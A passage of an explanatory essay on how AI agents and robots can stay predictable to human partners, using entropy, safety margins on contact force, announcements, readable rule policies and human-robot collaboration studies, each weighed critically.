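The team can't do better than 25% with separate randomness. If the teammates choose left with probabilities p and q, they win with probability pq when the opponent guesses "right" and (1 − p)(1 − q) when the opponent guesses "left", and at least one of these is always 25% or less. The shared toss doubles the winning rate because each choice has 1 bit of uncertainty for the opponent and none for the teammate.

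The guard with two sites could use the same approach by drawing a month's posts at random and giving the list to colleagues. They would always know where to find the guard, while an intruder would still face 0.81 bits of uncertainty each night. Two robots could use a pseudorandom generator with the same secret seed. But anyone who obtains the list or the seed can predict every choice, and a new teammate without it can predict no more than an intruder can. Some games also forbid secret understandings. In bridge, for example, partners must tell their opponents what their bids mean.

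### Fixed goals and limits, free moves

People often need to predict only some aspects of an agent's behaviour. A van that carries cash should vary its route and timetable so that robbers can't plan for it, but it should always stop at red lights, and its crew should always know the destination.

Entropy can be divided between such levels. Suppose a kitchen robot is equally likely to wash dishes or chop vegetables, and then takes one of eight equally good paths across the room. By the chain rule for entropy,

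$$H(\text{job},\text{path}) = H(\text{job}) + H(\text{path}\mid\text{job}) = 1 + 3 = 4 \text{ bits}.$$

If the more urgent job varies from day to day, an agent that always did the same job would earn less reward, but always taking the same path wouldn't reduce its reward. A moderate penalty on total entropy would therefore remove the 3 bits for the path and leave the 1 bit for the job. Total entropy would fall by 75%, but a cook deciding whether to start on the vegetables would be no better able to predict which job the agent will do. The designer could instead set separate penalty weights for the job and the path. The job's weight would be high in this kitchen, whereas people in a narrow corridor would care more about the path.

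Limits on an agent's behavior need separate treatment because entropy doesn't measure whether the agent stays within them. Suppose one robot chooses at random among eight paths that all avoid a marked area on the floor. Another takes the same path 99% of the time and cuts through the marked area the other 1%. The first robot's choice of path has 3 bits of entropy and the second's has 0.08, but a person standing in the marked area is safer with the first.

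*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* proposes a way to set limits on contact force while leaving the robot's moves open. The safety margin is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{F}{F_{\max}},$$

where F is the force on a person and F_max is the most that the situation allows. A push of 60 newtons against a limit of 100 has a margin of 0.4. For each possible action, the robot predicts a lower bound for the smallest margin that will occur. The designer might require that the actual margin falls below the bound in at most 5% of test trials. The robot should choose an action whose bound is above zero and otherwise switch to a fallback, such as stopping.

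Under this rule the robot has many options when it can see clearly and few when it can't. The paper recommends simple, recognisable fallbacks, and more predictable motion as uncertainty grows. This seems sensible, because people near a robot in trouble have little time to work out what it is doing. But the paper proposes this rule and reports no test of it, and people can't safely treat a limit that fails in 5% of trials as absolute. The bounds also depend on how well the robot predicts human movement.

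### Announcements and readable rules

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* argues that a robot should make itself understandable mainly through its motion. Lights, sounds or speech can clarify what the motion leaves unclear, if they come early enough for people to respond, but they shouldn't have to make up for confusing movements. If neither the motion nor these signals are enough, the robot should give way or ask.

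An announcement also has to be reliable. In the delivery example, suppose a correct guess is worth 10 points, each announcement loses the pair 1 point, and the partner always believes it. If the announcement is right with probability q, the pair earns 9 + 10q, compared with 18 for the fixed route. Announcing is therefore better only if the announcement is right more than 90% of the time. The more the partner gains from knowing the route, the more accurate the announcements have to be.

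McDonald and Gonzalez's experiment provides some evidence on how announcements affect people. In each training episode, their program drew random weights for small extra rewards, such as one for delivering a dish and one for putting an onion in a pot, and gave the agent these weights as an input. A single agent thus learned many ways of sharing the work. After training, a person could encourage or discourage each job, or leave it neutral.

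Each of the 116 participants played in two of five kitchens. In each kitchen, they played three rounds with hidden settings, three with settings they could see but not change, and three with settings they chose. After every round, they rated the agent on a 21-point scale. The table shows how much higher the ratings were when participants could see or choose the settings than when the settings were hidden, after adjusting for the score, the kitchen and the settings.

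| Condition | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants see the settings | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Participants choose the settings | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |

In the first two conditions the program chose the settings at random, so the range of behaviour was the same and only the participants' knowledge differed. Showing people what the agent was inclined to do made it seem more predictable, without a penalty on its behaviour or retraining. But the increase is modest on a 21-step scale, and the participants didn't have to predict anything, so some may have called the agent predictable just because they could see a description of it.

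An agent can also make its whole policy public. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write an Overcooked policy as two sets of if-then rules. One set predicts what the partner will do next, and the other uses that prediction to choose the agent's action. For example, if a soup is ready and the rules predict that the partner will deliver it, the agent can fetch onions for the next one.

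The rules improve through practice. A program plays a game with them, and the language model reads a record of the game, identifies a branch that caused trouble and rewrites it. The method keeps the new version only if it scores at least as well as the old one. After training, the agent follows the rules without calling the language model, which reduced its response time by 97.1% compared with two methods that call a model during play.

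With simulated partners, the policy scored 35.4% more than the average of eight other methods. Some of those methods were weak, and the policy's lead over the best of the eight, CausalPlan, was about 6%. Readable rules therefore don't have to lower reward, at least in a small game where a designer can list the possible actions in advance.

It is less clear whether the rules help a partner. The human test compared the full method only with two simpler versions of itself, and it measured reward, not whether people could predict the agent. The rules are also written as computer code, which helps an engineer check them but doesn't help someone playing a cook in the middle of a game. Size is also a problem, since a tree that is ten yes-or-no questions deep can have 1,024 endings.

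The rules also depend on the agent's prediction of what its partner will do, so a person who knows the rules still has to work out that prediction. One of the simpler versions chooses its action without using the prediction, which should make it easier to follow. It scored higher than the full method in 6 of 10 comparisons with simulated partners, but people scored higher on average with the full method in all five kitchens. There may well be a trade-off between making rules easy to follow and making them adapt to people. In a competitive game, publishing the rules would also help opponents, unless the rules include random choices.

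### Letting people direct the agent

A person who tells an agent what to do has less to predict, but this works only if they know enough to choose well. In the delivery example, a partner who knows which route is better can pick it, and the pair earns 10 + c minus the effort of giving the instruction. A partner who doesn't know will pick the worse route half the time, and the pair earns no more than with a fixed route. It is therefore better for whichever of the two has the relevant information to make the choice, whether the person gives an instruction or the agent announces its plan.

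In McDonald and Gonzalez's experiment, choosing the settings did not make the agent seem more predictable than only seeing them did. After adjusting for how closely participants thought the agent had followed its settings, the difference in perceived predictability was 0.01 steps. Ratings of effectiveness and enjoyment were still 0.94 and 0.83 steps higher when participants chose the settings, though they also judged the agent's lapses more harshly in that case. In the final round, most chose the partner they could control.

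The settings people chose suggest that some wanted a clear division of labour. In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better on average. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for predictability over points. People may also not have known which settings scored best, since they had played only three rounds with the controls.

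The agent was a competent partner. In a separate experiment with 59 people and neutral settings, it scored significantly higher in four of the five kitchens than an agent trained only with copies of itself. The exception was the kitchen where one cook has to pass supplies to the other.

Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026) studied control over a physical robot in *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*. Fourteen people each worked with a robot arm to assemble two pictures from 14 flat coloured pieces. In one condition, people moved whichever pieces they liked and told the robot aloud what to do, such as work on the left picture. In the other, a screen showed whether the person or the robot was to make each move.

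To choose its next piece, the robot multiplies several scores for each piece and takes the one with the lowest product above zero. A language model turns the spoken request into a score of 0.01 for pieces the person wants the robot to move, 100 for pieces the person wants to move themselves, and 1 for the rest. Another score, between 0 and 1, is higher for pieces close to the person's hand. A piece near the hand that the person asked the robot to move might score 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, so the robot would take it before a distant piece nobody mentioned, at 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. A piece the robot can't place yet gets a score of 0, which rules it out whatever the person says. The design combines fixed limits with free choices, though the person makes many of those choices.

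Participants found the robot's next action more predictable when they directed it, and they were less frustrated (p < 0.01 for both). They also finished sooner and spent less time idle (p < 0.001 for both). Twelve of the 14 preferred directing the robot, and one had no preference. The remaining person preferred the assigned moves and trusted the robot because it seemed to follow a strategy, though they didn't understand the strategy. This is a mild example of the over-trust that predictable machines can also encourage.

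People rated the more regular robot as less predictable. When the screen assigned the moves, nearly everyone got the same pieces in much the same order, but when people gave instructions, no two of them moved the same pieces in the same sequence. But each participant worked under each condition only once, so nobody could learn the regular order. With practice, the ratings might have been closer.

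The faster times are weaker evidence that directing the robot made it a better partner. With assigned moves, the person and the robot each placed seven pieces. When people were free to choose, they placed 8.7 on average and the robot made about a quarter fewer moves, so some of the time saved probably came from people doing more of the work. People who could direct the robot could also choose their own moves, so the experiment changed two things at once. One reported breakdown of answers, about how well people understood the assigned moves, also includes a group of 1%, which is impossible with 14 participants.

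The robot also had help that it would not have in a real workshop. The camera system was too slow to track all 14 pieces, so an experimenter watched the participants and told the program which moves they had made. Spoken requests took effect only after the robot had finished its current move, so people could influence what it did next but would have needed a separate control to stop it mid-move.
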